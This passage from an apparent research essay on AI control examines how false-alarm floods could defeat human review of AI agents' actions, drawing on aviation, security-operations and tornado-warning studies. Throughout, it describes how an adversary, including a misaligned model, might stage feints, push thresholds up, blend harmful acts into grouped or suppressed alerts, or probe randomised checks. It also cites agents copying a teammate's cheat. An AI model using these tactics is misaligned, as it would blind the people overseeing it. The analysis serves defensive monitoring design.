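The study by Wickens and colleagues is strong evidence that trained people can still act on true alerts despite many false alarms. It did not try to separate the effects of trust and workload, but it found no drop in response to true alerts for either to explain. Its main limitation for AI oversight is that air traffic controllers watch the aircraft anyway, so the alert is often their second source of information. For someone reviewing AI agents, the alert may be the only reason to look at a record. The false alarm ratios in the study were also far below the 99% that a monitor for rare events can have.

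In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a West African system with a ratio that high. Over 11 months it produced 315 conflict alerts, of which 313 were false, mostly because the system had mistaken one aircraft for two. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73% said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and 27% said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

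The system produced only about one alert a day, which can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. The 27% is therefore some of the best evidence that false alarms can make professionals dismiss alerts even when they are not overloaded. But the figure relies on what controllers said they did, and some may have recognised the fault at a glance. There were also only two true alerts in 11 months, too few to measure how often controllers missed one.

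*Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* tested airport security screeners with an automated explosives detector. When 70% of the detector's alarms were false and its false positive rate was 20%, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. The published summary does not separate the effects of distrust and workload.

The difference between screeners and controllers is probably due in large part to what they can see. A controller can usually see whether two aircraft are converging, but a well-hidden explosive may look like an ordinary bag to a screener. The screener then has to choose between the detector and their own eyes, and the detector's past false alarms are a reason to doubt it. Reviewers of AI agents would be like the controllers when an agent has plainly deleted someone's files. They would be like the screeners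 when each step looks reasonable and only the purpose is harmful, which is presumably the kind of act an adversary would prefer.

### Experiments with security alerts

The closest existing job to reviewing alerts about AI agents is that of analysts in a security operations centre, the team that reviews alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers. Real analysts are hard to recruit for experiments, so Roden and Layman (2020), in *Cry Wolf*, released a web platform that simulates the work. It has 73 alerts modelled on real ones from their university. Each alert reports logins to one account from two distant cities within a short time. The cause could be a stolen password or something harmless, such as a phone that connects through its home country.

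The main experiment on this platform is Layman and Roden's *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). They analysed the results of 51 volunteers, recruited largely through university courses and computing mailing lists. Each volunteer judged 50 alerts and decided which to escalate to a senior analyst. For 25 of them, half the alerts were false, and for the other 26, 86% were. The median results were:

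| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all the alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alarms caught an average of 69% of real attacks, against 78% in the other group, but chance could explain the gap. Each person in the group with more false alarms saw only seven true alerts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

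Most of the fall from 80% to 33% follows from the base rate. If someone escalates 78% of true alerts and 20% of false ones in both groups, 80% of their escalations will be correct in the first group and 39% in the second. The two groups also judged almost the same share of alerts correctly, 75% and 76% on average.

Participants took about 21 seconds per alert when most were false and 16 seconds when half were, so they became slower instead of more dismissive. One reported escalating doubtful alerts so that no threat would go unnoticed. If a higher false alarm ratio increased real reviewers' time per alert by the same 37%, the team of ten that can clear 160 half-hour alerts a day would clear only about 117, too few to keep up with its usual 120. But false alerts may take longer to judge than true ones, and Layman and Roden did not compare the two.

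Because everyone saw the same number of alerts, this experiment separates the effect of the false alarm ratio from the effect of volume. It does not measure trust. Participants had little chance to lose trust in the system because they did not know how reliable it was, never learned whether they had been right, and finished within an hour. Layman and Roden also cite an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on malicious emails, which found worse detection only when 99% of the alarms were false. The 100,000-action example has the same ratio, so a result at 86% offers limited reassurance.

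In *SAIBERSOC* (Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues, 2020), 124 students in 63 groups looked for two staged attacks among alerts from recorded network traffic. They used the software of a working security operations centre at a Dutch university. For about half the groups, the researchers switched off 14% of the detection rules. These rules covered matters the university did not care about, such as the use of chat programs. Neither attack triggered them, so every group had the same evidence of the attacks.

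One attack set off several high-priority alerts, and the groups with fewer irrelevant alerts found it about as often as the others. The other attack set off only one, and the groups with fewer irrelevant alerts had about three times the odds of reporting it. An adversary who hides one harmful act among many false alarms is trying to create this second situation.

The experiment can't separate distrust from workload, since removing the rules reduced both the number of alerts and the share that were irrelevant. Workload is the more likely cause, because the students knew there was at least one real attack and had only 50 minutes to find it. They had little reason or time to stop trusting the alerts.

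### What analysts say about their work

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security operations centre staff and interviewed 21. One lead analyst said that 99% of alarms were false but that the team still had to look at them. Analysts who monitor other companies' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, partly for fear of fines or of seeming incompetent. Like Layman and Roden's participants, they tended to escalate when in doubt.

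This protects the first stage of review but moves the work to the next one. Alahmadi and colleagues recount how hackers stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A new detection tool raised an alarm, and analysts in Bangalore passed it to a team in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool, but their account does not show whether scepticism or a shortage of time was to blame.

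The interviews contain both explanations. Analysts said that they looked first at the tools they trusted, and that nobody had time to review every alert from a badly written rule. The researchers did not measure how often analysts responded to true and false alerts, so the interviews can't show which explanation matters more.

Analysts also attributed most of their false alarms to what one of them called benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches activity that has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also the name of a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the analysts could not switch the rule off because a real attack would trigger it too.

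An analyst who sees the same type of false alarm every day may stop taking that type seriously while still trusting the rest of the system. An adversary could therefore need far fewer feints to discredit a monitor than the overall false alarm ratio suggests. If a category normally has four alerts a month, two of them real, 12 feints in a month would raise its false alarm ratio from 50% to 88%. To take advantage of this, the adversary would have to commit a harmful act in that same category.

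Experienced analysts may be especially likely to judge an alert by its resemblance to earlier ones. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees gave correct verdicts 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have known more than they could put into words, but if they were relying on familiarity, they could miss a harmful act that resembled a familiar false alarm.

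### AI models as reviewers

An AI reviewer does not tire, so the fatigue in Turan's simulation does not apply to it. It could still learn to dismiss alerts, either from earlier verdicts in its context (the text it reads before it answers) or from retraining on reviewers' past decisions.

The evidence on how earlier verdicts in an AI reviewer's context affect its judgment is indirect. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" went on to cheat, so a verdict in a shared record can strongly affect what a model does next. An AI reviewer that has just read 50 alerts marked "false" might likewise be quicker to dismiss the next one. But Vaid's agents had a reason to copy the cheat, while an AI reviewer has no equally obvious reason to copy an earlier verdict.

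A company can avoid the problem by having a fresh copy of the model review each alert without seeing the earlier ones. This is an advantage of AI reviewers, since people can't forget on request. But a copy with no history can't notice that the same agent has caused a dozen strange false alarms this month.

Retraining could have a more lasting effect. In the 100,000-action example, a model that dismissed all 1,009 alerts would be right 99% of the time, so training that rewarded only overall accuracy would do little to teach it to detect the nine real ones. Developers can correct for this by giving missed events more weight, but wrong labels are harder to correct. If hurried reviewers dismissed four of the nine real alerts, the training data would label four harmful actions as harmless, and every copy of the retrained model could make the same mistake.

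Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a similar feedback loop in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to what they approve, and argue that training could then reinforce the poor oversight. Their position paper draws on research about people and automation but does not measure the loop.

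The effect of context would be easy to test. A researcher could show a model the same real alert after 0, 10 or 100 false ones and count how often it dismissed the real one. Repeating the test with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the false alerts caused any change or the model just does worse with more to read.

### How much of the third premise holds

The third premise holds for trained reviewers when they can't check an alert, when checking leaves them unsure, or when other work competes for their time. It is doubtful when they can check an alert easily and have to respond to it, because false alarms then seem more likely to slow them down than to make them stop believing the monitor's alerts. Much of the damage would then come through the second premise, since slower reviews leave less capacity for the next alert.

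None of these studies was both controlled and long enough to show how trust changes over weeks of work, and none included an opponent. An experiment to fill these gaps would give working reviewers either few or many alerts a day, and independently vary whether half or nearly all of the alerts were false. Researchers would plant harmful acts among the alerts, measure how many the reviewers caught, and ask the reviewers how much they trusted the monitor. In some groups, a human opponent would stage the false alarms and try to make the harmful acts look like them.

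Testing this on trained reviewers is feasible, since the method in *SAIBERSOC* was designed to insert staged attacks into working security operations centres, but it would be expensive. By the usual statistical standards, the test would need about 200 planted harmful acts in each group to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in the share caught, and more if some reviewers are much better than others.

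## Where to set the alert threshold

The fourth premise is that when the defender cuts the number of alerts, real events get through. The simplest way for a company to cut alerts is to raise the monitor's threshold. The monitor will then miss more harmful actions, but reviewers will have more time for the remaining alerts.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard rule for deciding when to warn. Suppose that responding to a warning costs C whether or not the event happens, and that failing to respond costs L if it does. If the event has probability p, not responding costs pL on average. Responding is cheaper when C is less than pL, so a forecaster should warn when

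p > C ÷ L.

This assumes that a response prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only part, L should be the part it prevents.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each spend an hour running to the flock, they lose $60 of work at $10 an hour. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio is 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of the alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding when about 67% were.

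The same rule can set the threshold for an AI monitor. Suppose a review costs $50 of staff time and, if the action is harmful, prevents $20,000 of damage. The cost is 1/400 of the damage prevented, so an alert is worth reviewing if its chance of being real is higher than 1 in 400. In the 100,000-action example, 1 in 112 of the monitor's 1,009 daily alerts is real, so on average they are well worth reviewing.

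The average share of alerts that are real can mislead, because the least suspicious alerts are less likely to be real than the others. Suppose a stricter threshold had a 60% probability of detection and a 0.1% false positive rate. The monitor would then raise about 106 alerts a day, 6 of them real. The looser threshold adds 903 alerts, of which only 3 are real, or 1 in 301. That is still above the break-even rate of 1 in 400. Reviewing the extra alerts would cost about $45,000 a day and prevent $60,000 of damage, so a company that could review everything should keep the looser threshold.

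### When false alarms reduce compliance

The basic rule assumes that people respond to every warning. Roulston and Smith dropped this assumption. In their simplest version, the forecast probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. If t is the threshold, q the share of warnings that people act on and c the ratio C ÷ L, the average cost as a share of L is

½ + qc(1 − t) − ½q(1 − t²).

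The first term is the cost if nobody ever responds, the second is the cost of responding, and the third is the loss that responses prevent.

If q stays the same whatever the threshold, the best threshold is still c. Warnings are less valuable when people ignore half of them, but the forecaster should still issue them at the same threshold. The best threshold changes if the extra false alarms from a lower threshold make people respond less. Roulston and Smith first assumed that q equals t, so that people act on 30% of the warnings issued at a 30% threshold. When responding costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%.

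Their formula gives these average costs for the shepherd's village:

| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No warnings | $300 |
| Warn at 10%, and villagers always respond | $57 |
| Warn at 10%, and villagers respond 10% of the time | $276 |
| Warn at 59%, and villagers respond 59% of the time | $199 |

When villagers dislike false alarms, the best threshold is 59%, but it recovers only about a third of what the village loses through poor compliance.

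Roulston and Smith then varied the strength of the false-alarm effect and how often forecasters are confident that an event will happen. Raising the threshold helped most when confident forecasts were common and people were only slightly intolerant of false alarms. In the best case, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, a threshold of about 30% cut the average cost by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, the saving was below 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings and forecasters could hardly ever issue one.

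Monitors for AI agents are probably closer to the second case, because harmful actions are rare. Even at the stricter threshold in the example, only about 1 alert in 18 is real, so reviewers who had stopped trusting the monitor would have little reason to trust it again. The experiments on trained reviewers also suggest that many keep checking unreliable alarms when they can. Restoring trust is therefore a weak reason to raise an AI monitor's threshold.

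Roulston and Smith acknowledge that nobody knows much about how compliance varies with the threshold in practice. They add that it may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time. An adversary could exploit this by staging a series of feints, because a company that followed the rule would respond by raising its threshold.

### When reviewers run out of time

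A better reason to raise the threshold is that reviewers have limited time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) assumes a large organisation where reviewers were short of time even before AI agents began proposing code changes.

An extra review costs $50 when reviewers have time to spare. When they don't, it also leaves another alert unreviewed. If they pick alerts at random from the 1,009, that other alert has a 1 in 112 chance of being real, so ignoring it allows about $180 of preventable damage on average. An alert is then worth adding to the queue only if its chance of being real is above 1 in 112, instead of 1 in 400. The effective cost of a review starts to rise before reviewers reach full capacity, because each extra alert makes the others wait longer.

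Reviewers who can clear 250 alerts a day, as in the earlier backlog example, catch about 2 of the 10 harmful actions at the looser threshold. At the stricter threshold, the monitor misses 4 harmful actions instead of 1, but reviewers can check all 106 alerts and catch the other 6, assuming they recognise every harmful action they review. Turan's simulated reviewer also did better when the monitor escalated fewer actions.

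If alerts with higher scores are more likely to be real, the best threshold on an ordinary day is at or above the one that produces just enough alerts to fill the reviewers' time. A lower threshold would produce more alerts than they can review, and the added ones would be less likely to be real. Assuming that reviewers pick alerts at random exaggerates the harm from a low threshold, since a team could review the highest scores first.

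### When the false alerts are deliberate

A stricter threshold removes 900 of the 1,000 accidental false alarms in the example, because most harmless activity looks only slightly suspicious. But feints still trigger alerts if an adversary has made them suspicious enough to exceed the stricter threshold.

Suppose an adversary adds 400 false alerts a day that pass the stricter threshold. Reviewers now face 506 alerts and can clear 250, so they catch about 3 of the 6 real ones. The company might respond by raising the threshold again, to a level with 30% detection and a false positive rate of 0.01%. The table shows what reviewers would catch if all the feints also passed that threshold:

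| Threshold | Ordinary alerts per day | Harmful actions caught, no flood | Harmful actions caught, 400 feints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,009 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Strict | 106 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Strictest | 13 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

In this example, raising the threshold during the flood lowers the catch from 3 to 1.8. Even if the new threshold stopped every feint, reviewers would catch only 3, the same as with the old threshold, because the monitor would flag no more than 3.

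If a company raises the threshold to cope with false alarms, a harmful act that scores between the old threshold and the new one no longer leaves an alert for investigators to find. An adversary who can't make a harmful act look innocent might therefore flood the monitor with false alarms until the company raises the threshold above that act's score.

The fourth premise is therefore only half true of thresholds. Raising the threshold always lets more harmful actions past the monitor, but it can increase the number that people catch if the false alarms are accidental. The company should raise the threshold before an attack. At the strict threshold, reviewers have time for 144 more alerts a day, so the first 144 feints don't reduce the number of harmful actions they catch. With a lower threshold that filled all 250 reviews, they might catch 7 harmful actions on an ordinary day instead of 6,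 but every feint would then take time from another alert.

### Secret and random thresholds

A rational attacker can also evade a fixed threshold by keeping attacks just below it, as Lisý, Kessl and Pevný point out in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*. Lowering the threshold at least forces attackers to use less damaging attacks to stay hidden, according to the survey *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019).

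A company can keep its threshold secret, but an adversary may be able to infer it. At an approval gate, an agent learns whether each action needed permission, so every action reveals something about the threshold. An agent gets no such immediate feedback if people review its sessions only afterwards. The threshold is harder to hide from agents like OpenAI's internal ones, which can read some of the code behind the company's safeguards.

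An attacker can learn less about a threshold that varies at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) models the contest as a game and finds that the defender must randomise among a small set of rules based on how much the attacker would gain from each attack. A review of earlier work in *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) reports that random thresholds may force a strategic attacker to use less efficient attacks.

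In the running example, the company could use the strict threshold for most actions and the loose one for a random 16%. This would add about 144 alerts a day, just enough to fill the reviewers' spare time, and catch one more harmful action every two days. The main benefit is deterrence, because a harmful act that scores just below the strict threshold would have a 16% chance of review. An adversary who tried ten such acts would have an 83% chance of being caught at least once.

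Random thresholds work less well against an opponent who can test them repeatedly. In simulations from *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), an attacker who repeated each test and discarded inconsistent answers did almost as well as against a defender who did not randomise, with an average difference of 5.1%. The repeated tests took more effort, and in AI monitoring many of them would trigger alerts.

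Secrecy and randomness do little to prevent flooding. An adversary who wants to trigger alerts does not need to know the exact threshold, since a sufficiently suspicious feint will pass any threshold the company is likely to use. A flood also uses up the spare time needed for random checks. However, randomness makes it harder for an adversary to tell whether a flood has led the company to raise its threshold, and therefore when a harmful act would be safe to attempt.

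### Thresholds that depend on severity

The cost-loss rule implies that a company should use different thresholds for different kinds of action. If a $50 review could prevent $2 million of damage, it is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1 in 40,000. The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is already higher than that, so if such actions are harmful as often as others, the company should review all of them, whether or not the monitor raises an alert. If the possible damage is only $2,000, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above 1 in 40.

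The possible damage can also change over time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) notes that earlier research on thresholds had not dealt with strategic attackers in cases where the damage depends on a physical system's changing state. An AI agent's mistakes may do more damage during a software release than on a quiet weekend, which would justify a lower threshold during the release.

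Attackers can exploit a predictable rule of this kind. The 2019 survey describes research by Schlenker in which a defender who investigates only high-value targets leaves an attacker free to attack moderate-value ones. A low threshold for severe cases also makes feints easier, because a harmless action only has to look as if it might be severe to trigger an alert.

A company can reduce the second problem by limiting which agents may take the most dangerous actions. If only two agents can delete customer records, the monitor should raise few alerts about deletion on an ordinary day, and a sudden burst of 50 would be easy to trace.

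### What happened when US forecasters raised their threshold

US tornado warnings show that a higher threshold can have drawbacks in practice. In 2005 the National Weather Service had more false alarms than its target allowed. It explained that, according to surveys of emergency managers and the media, more false alarms were "tolerable" if warnings became earlier and more accurate. Opinion shifted after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, when investigators found that many people in Joplin, Missouri, had become complacent about the sirens.

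*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, by Brooks and Correia, reports what followed. In 2011, forecasters warned of 70% of tornadoes before they touched down. This fell to about 63% in 2012 and stayed between 47% and 53% from 2013 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with no warning rose from 21% in 2011 to 36% in 2016. Warnings issued before touchdown gave an average of 15.6 minutes' notice from 2012 to 2016, down from 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011.

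Brooks and Correia distinguish forecasters' skill at telling which storms will produce tornadoes from their threshold, the amount of evidence they require before warning. Less skilled forecasters would tend to miss more tornadoes without issuing fewer false alarms. Instead, false alarms and detection both fell, which suggests that skill stayed about the same and the threshold rose. Severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, changed little in 2012.

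The improvement in false alarms looks small. In official figures reported by the Christian Science Monitor, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while the probability of detection fell from 75% to 58%. The average lead time, which counts an unwarned tornado as zero minutes, fell from 15 minutes to 8. Under Brooks and Correia's model, detection should fall about twice as much as the false alarm ratio, which would be about 6 points here, but it fell by 17. Part of the difference may be because the default length of a warning also fell, from 45 minutes to 30, so more tornadoes formed after a warning had expired.

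However, the drop in the false alarm ratio understates the drop in the number of false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 tornadoes and each needs one warning. Forecasters would issue about 2,030 false warnings under the 2011 figures and about 1,350 under the 2015 figures. The public would hear a third fewer false alarms, but forecasters would miss 170 more tornadoes. Of the 845 or so warnings that forecasters no longer issued, about 20% would have been correct. By the cost-loss rule, dropping them was right only if responding to a warning costs more than about a fifth of the loss it prevents, or if fewer false alarms made people respond much better to the remaining warnings.

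The missed tornadoes were mostly weak. Brooks and Correia found that detection fell most for tornadoes in the two lowest damage categories, although lead times fell for strong tornadoes too. Bewley and colleagues report that the service kept meeting its lead-time goal for the three most damaging categories, even though it had missed its goal for tornadoes overall since 2011. Brooks and Correia also cite research by Simmons and Sutter suggesting that lead times beyond 15 minutes save few or no additional lives. The harm may therefore have been much smaller than one would expect from the fall in detection. But nobody can say whether the change saved lives overall, because the service has no official measure of the lives its warnings save.

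Not everyone blames the threshold for the decline. Bewley and colleagues could not determine the cause. Gerard (2026), a meteorologist who joined the service in the 1990s, wrote *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* after forecasters failed to warn of a tornado in New Mexico. Gerard argues that the service stopped treating tornado warnings as its top priority, let training decline and still relies on generalists in 122 local offices. A slow loss of expertise would not easily explain a sudden change in 2012 that did not affect thunderstorm warnings, but it may help explain why detection has not recovered.

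The official goals have moved in the same direction as the warnings. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget* (2006) set goals for 2011 of 76% detection, a 15-minute lead time and a 74% false alarm ratio. Today's goals are 72%, 13 minutes and 71%. In 2007 the service changed how it calculates these measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Canada's detection target is only 50%, according to the Northern Tornadoes Project's *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025).

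If a company raises its AI monitor's alert threshold, the events it misses may not be mostly minor. The tornadoes that forecasters miss tend to be the less dangerous ones, because weak tornadoes are small and brief. But a misaligned model or an outside attacker can make a very harmful act look minor, and has the most reason to do so when the act is serious.

### Watches, warnings and probabilities

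A warning service can use more than one threshold. The US service issues tornado watches when tornadoes are possible, warnings when one is imminent or under way, and emergencies for the most dangerous cases. Graham (2026), the service's director, counted 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 and 643 watches for tornadoes or severe thunderstorms. A watch usually covers a much larger area than a warning and calls for less action, such as following the forecast. Because that response takes little effort, the cost-loss rule allows a lower threshold for a watch than for a warning that sends people to their basements.

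AI monitoring can use the same idea. If an automated investigation costs $5 and a human review costs $50, the investigation is worthwhile at odds of 1 in 4,000 and the review at 1 in 400. The company could keep a low threshold for recording and automatically investigating alerts, and a higher one for sending them to people. If it had to raise the higher threshold during a flood of alerts, it would still have a record of every alert below that threshold, and people could review those alerts later.

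Grades help only if people understand them and use the high ones sparingly. *Measuring Tornado Warning Reception, Comprehension, and Response in the United States*, by Ripberger, Krocak and colleagues, reviewed earlier surveys of whether people could tell a tornado watch from a warning. The share who could ranged from 47% in an Alabama study to over 95% in an Arkansas one. A company can train its reviewers, so confusion over names should be a smaller problem. Overuse of high grades is more serious, as at Milford Haven, where the control system displayed most alarms as high priority.

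A grade can describe either how likely an event is or how much damage it would do, and the cost-loss rule requires both. OpenAI's severity levels mainly describe how bad the behaviour is, so a reviewer who sees only "level 3" does not know how likely it is that the behaviour occurred. Probability alone is not enough either, because a 1% chance that an agent has copied customer records may deserve attention before a 50% chance that it has overstated its success.

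Roulston and Smith favour giving people the probability itself. A forecaster who issues a plain warning has to guess what responding will cost people and how many false alarms they will tolerate. If people know the probability, they can apply their own cost-loss ratios. A hospital that needs half an hour to move its patients can act at a lower probability than a family with a basement.

Ugarov's *Lives Saved versus Time Lost* estimated the benefit from surveys of American households. In tornado-prone areas, 59% of the online respondents said that a 10% chance of a tornado within ten miles would lead them to take some protective action, which could just mean seeking more information. In the postal survey, 60% said they would act at a 20% chance, the lowest probability it asked about. A standard warning implies a chance of roughly 35% over the same area. Many people therefore seem to want to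 hear about less likely threats, perhaps including some that forecasters stopped warning about after 2011.

Ugarov concluded that replacing yes-or-no warnings with probabilities would be worth $76 million to $139 million a year, much of it from fewer deaths and injuries. People would probably spend more total time sheltering or watching the weather, but those for whom sheltering is a greater burden could wait until the risk was higher. These estimates are based on what people said they would do in a postal survey sent to 10,600 addresses, which only 718 people answered. *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) summarises earlier experiments in which probabilities improved people's decisions, though they still did not achieve the best possible results.

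The first difficulty with an AI monitor is turning its score into a probability, because a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80% chance of harm. To estimate that chance, the company would have to check in past reviews how often alerts with that score turned out to be real, and for rare harms it may have only a handful of examples.

A flood of feints also makes the monitor's estimate of the chance that an alert is real wrong. At the strict threshold, 6 of 106 alerts are real on an ordinary day, or about 5.7%. Once an adversary adds 400 feints, the true figure falls to about 1.2%, but a monitor that relied on past records would still display 5.7%. Weather services have never had to solve this problem because storms don't react to forecasts. Even so, 1.2% is nearly five times the 1 in 400 chance at which a review becomes worthwhile in the example. By the cost-loss rule, all 506 alerts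 would still be worth reviewing, so the company would do better to find more review time than to raise the threshold.

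## Sorting alerts when not all can be reviewed

A company can also cut its reviewers' workload through triage, which means deciding which alerts they see first, later or not at all. If there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, some real ones will go unreviewed under any method, so the fourth premise holds for triage too. But some methods make it easier for an adversary to predict which alerts nobody will review, and a predictable gap is far more useful to it than a random one.

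### Ranking by score and by possible harm

The simplest method is to review the alerts with the highest scores first. In the 100,000-action example, reviewers who can clear 250 alerts a day would catch 6 or 7 of the 10 harmful actions this way, compared with about 2 if they picked alerts at random. The effective threshold changes with the workload, since reviewers get further down the list on quiet days than on busy ones.

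Feints raise that threshold. An adversary wants feints to look suspicious and the harmful act to look innocent, so the feints may well score higher. If 400 feints a day outranked every harmful action, reviewers would use all 250 reviews on feints and catch no harmful actions, while picking alerts at random would still catch one or two.

Ranking by possible harm follows from the cost-loss rule. The company multiplies the chance that an alert is real by the damage a review would prevent, then divides by the time the review takes. An hour-long review with a 1% chance of preventing $2 million of damage is worth about $333 a minute. A five-minute review with a 50% chance of preventing $2,000 of damage is worth $200 a minute, so that alert comes second even though it is much more likely to be real.

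The US Air Force gives priority to alerts with a high risk rating and to those from its most critical systems, according to *Don't Bury your Head in Warnings*, by Schlenker, Xu and colleagues. This order makes the best use of reviewers' time if events don't react to it. But an attacker who learns the order can turn to whatever is reviewed last, and the same problem arises with thresholds that depend on severity.

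*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested a harm-first policy on data from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where software can raise an alert when employees open the records of patients they may know, such as neighbours or co-workers. The simulated employees knew how investigators set priorities and chose whose records to misuse accordingly. Investigating the most harmful kinds of access first did very poorly because the employees could pick a kind that investigators would not reach.

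### Grouping similar alerts

Grouping combines alerts that seem to have the same cause into a single case. This can save a lot of work, because one event often sets off many alerts. In *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) ran recorded attacks through Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. One brute-force attack, which tries many passwords in turn, raised 1,230 alerts, and an infiltration of the network raised 2,266. A team that recognised each attack as one event would review two cases instead of almost 3,500 alerts.

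Grouping works very well against a crude flood, since 400 near-identical feints become one case. An adversary can respond by making every feint different, though this takes more effort. More dangerously, it can make the harmful act resemble the feints, so that they all end up in the same case. A reviewer who opens 20 of the 401 alerts in that case has only a 5% chance of seeing the harmful act, and might otherwise close the case after finding only harmless alerts. Yan and colleagues note that the grouping methods they reviewed do not account for how attackers will adapt.

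A company can reduce this risk by having software compare all the alerts in a case and show the reviewer the ones whose consequences differ most from the rest. If 400 alerts are about agents reading a file and one is about an agent that also sent the file elsewhere, the reviewer should see that one first.

### Suppression rules

Suppose a routine backup job causes 300 of the 1,000 daily false alarms, and each takes five minutes to clear. A suppression rule that hides them takes a few minutes to write and saves 25 hours of review a day.

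In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products draw on. When a rule raises too many false alarms, maintainers often add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule no longer raises an alert. For example, one rule was meant to detect tampering with a computer's security software but also raised an alert whenever that software upgraded itself, so a maintainer excluded changes made by the machine's own account.

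Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 87% of exclusions were still in force three years later. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they usually did so within a year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions persist because people tend to review a detection rule when it keeps raising alerts, and an exclusion stops those alerts.

Maintainers were also no more likely to remove an exclusion when it mattered more. Some detection rules are the only ones in the collection that cover a certain attack technique, so if one of them has an exclusion, no other rule covers what it excludes. Of the 71 exclusions on such rules, 63 (89%) were still in place, compared with 86% on other rules.

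The study suggests that a suppression rule will usually outlast the problem that led to it unless someone has the job of reviewing it. These figures don't show that the exclusions were mistakes, since a backup program that was harmless in 2022 is probably still harmless and its exclusion should stay. SigmaHQ's maintainers also serve many organisations at once, so a company that manages its own rules might do better or worse.

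Suppression rules are an attractive target for an adversary because a week of feints could lead a company to add a rule that hides the same kind of alert for years. The harmful act would have to fit the rule's conditions, but this is often easy. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found that a program with no special privileges could match 64% of the file locations and names in exclusions, since anyone can choose a file's name. Another 33% required permission to write to a protected part of the system.

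For AI agents, the equivalent precaution is to base suppression rules on things the company controls, such as an agent's account or permissions, rather than on anything the agent writes. The company can also set each rule to expire unless somebody renews it, keep a record of the hidden alerts, and have people review a random few of them.

### A first review by an AI model

An AI model can examine every alert before a person sees any. Suppose it dismisses 95% of accidental false alarms but also 10% of real alerts. Of the 1,009 alerts in the running example, about 58 would reach people, 8 of them real. Reviewers could check all 58, catching 8 of the day's 10 harmful actions, more than with ranking alone.

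The AI reviewer also makes flooding harder. The team now has 192 reviews a day to spare. If the AI reviewer dismissed feints as often as accidental false alarms, an adversary would need 3,840 feints a day to use them up. If half the feints were convincing enough to reach people, 384 a day would be enough.

The main doubt is how well AI models judge difficult cases. In Turan's tests on 125 hard actions, a stronger Anthropic model, Sonnet, did only slightly better than Haiku, which produced the main results. Averaged over possible thresholds, about 35% of the actions that Sonnet would have let through were dangerous, compared with 37% for Haiku and 66% if actions were let through at random. The gap between the models is small enough that disagreement over which actions are dangerous could explain it. Both models would presumably do better on ordinary alerts, but an adversary would look for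 hard cases.

An AI reviewer that dismisses a certain harmful act once will also probably dismiss it again, so an adversary who finds such an act can repeat it with little risk. People can limit this by reviewing a random sample of the dismissed alerts. In the example, the AI reviewer dismisses about 951 alerts a day, and the 192 spare reviews would cover 20% of them. Convincing feints would compete for the same reviews, so the company would have to reserve time for random checks even when other alerts were waiting.

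### Matching alerts to reviewers

A company can try to predict who would judge each alert best, instead of sending every alert through the same stages. Researchers call this learning to defer. The system estimates how likely an AI model and a person are each to be right about a case, then decides which of them should handle it.

Turan credits one of these systems, FALCON, with the idea of a reviewer who tires. FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, uses both the case and the number of cases the person has already judged. To show why that number matters, Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50.

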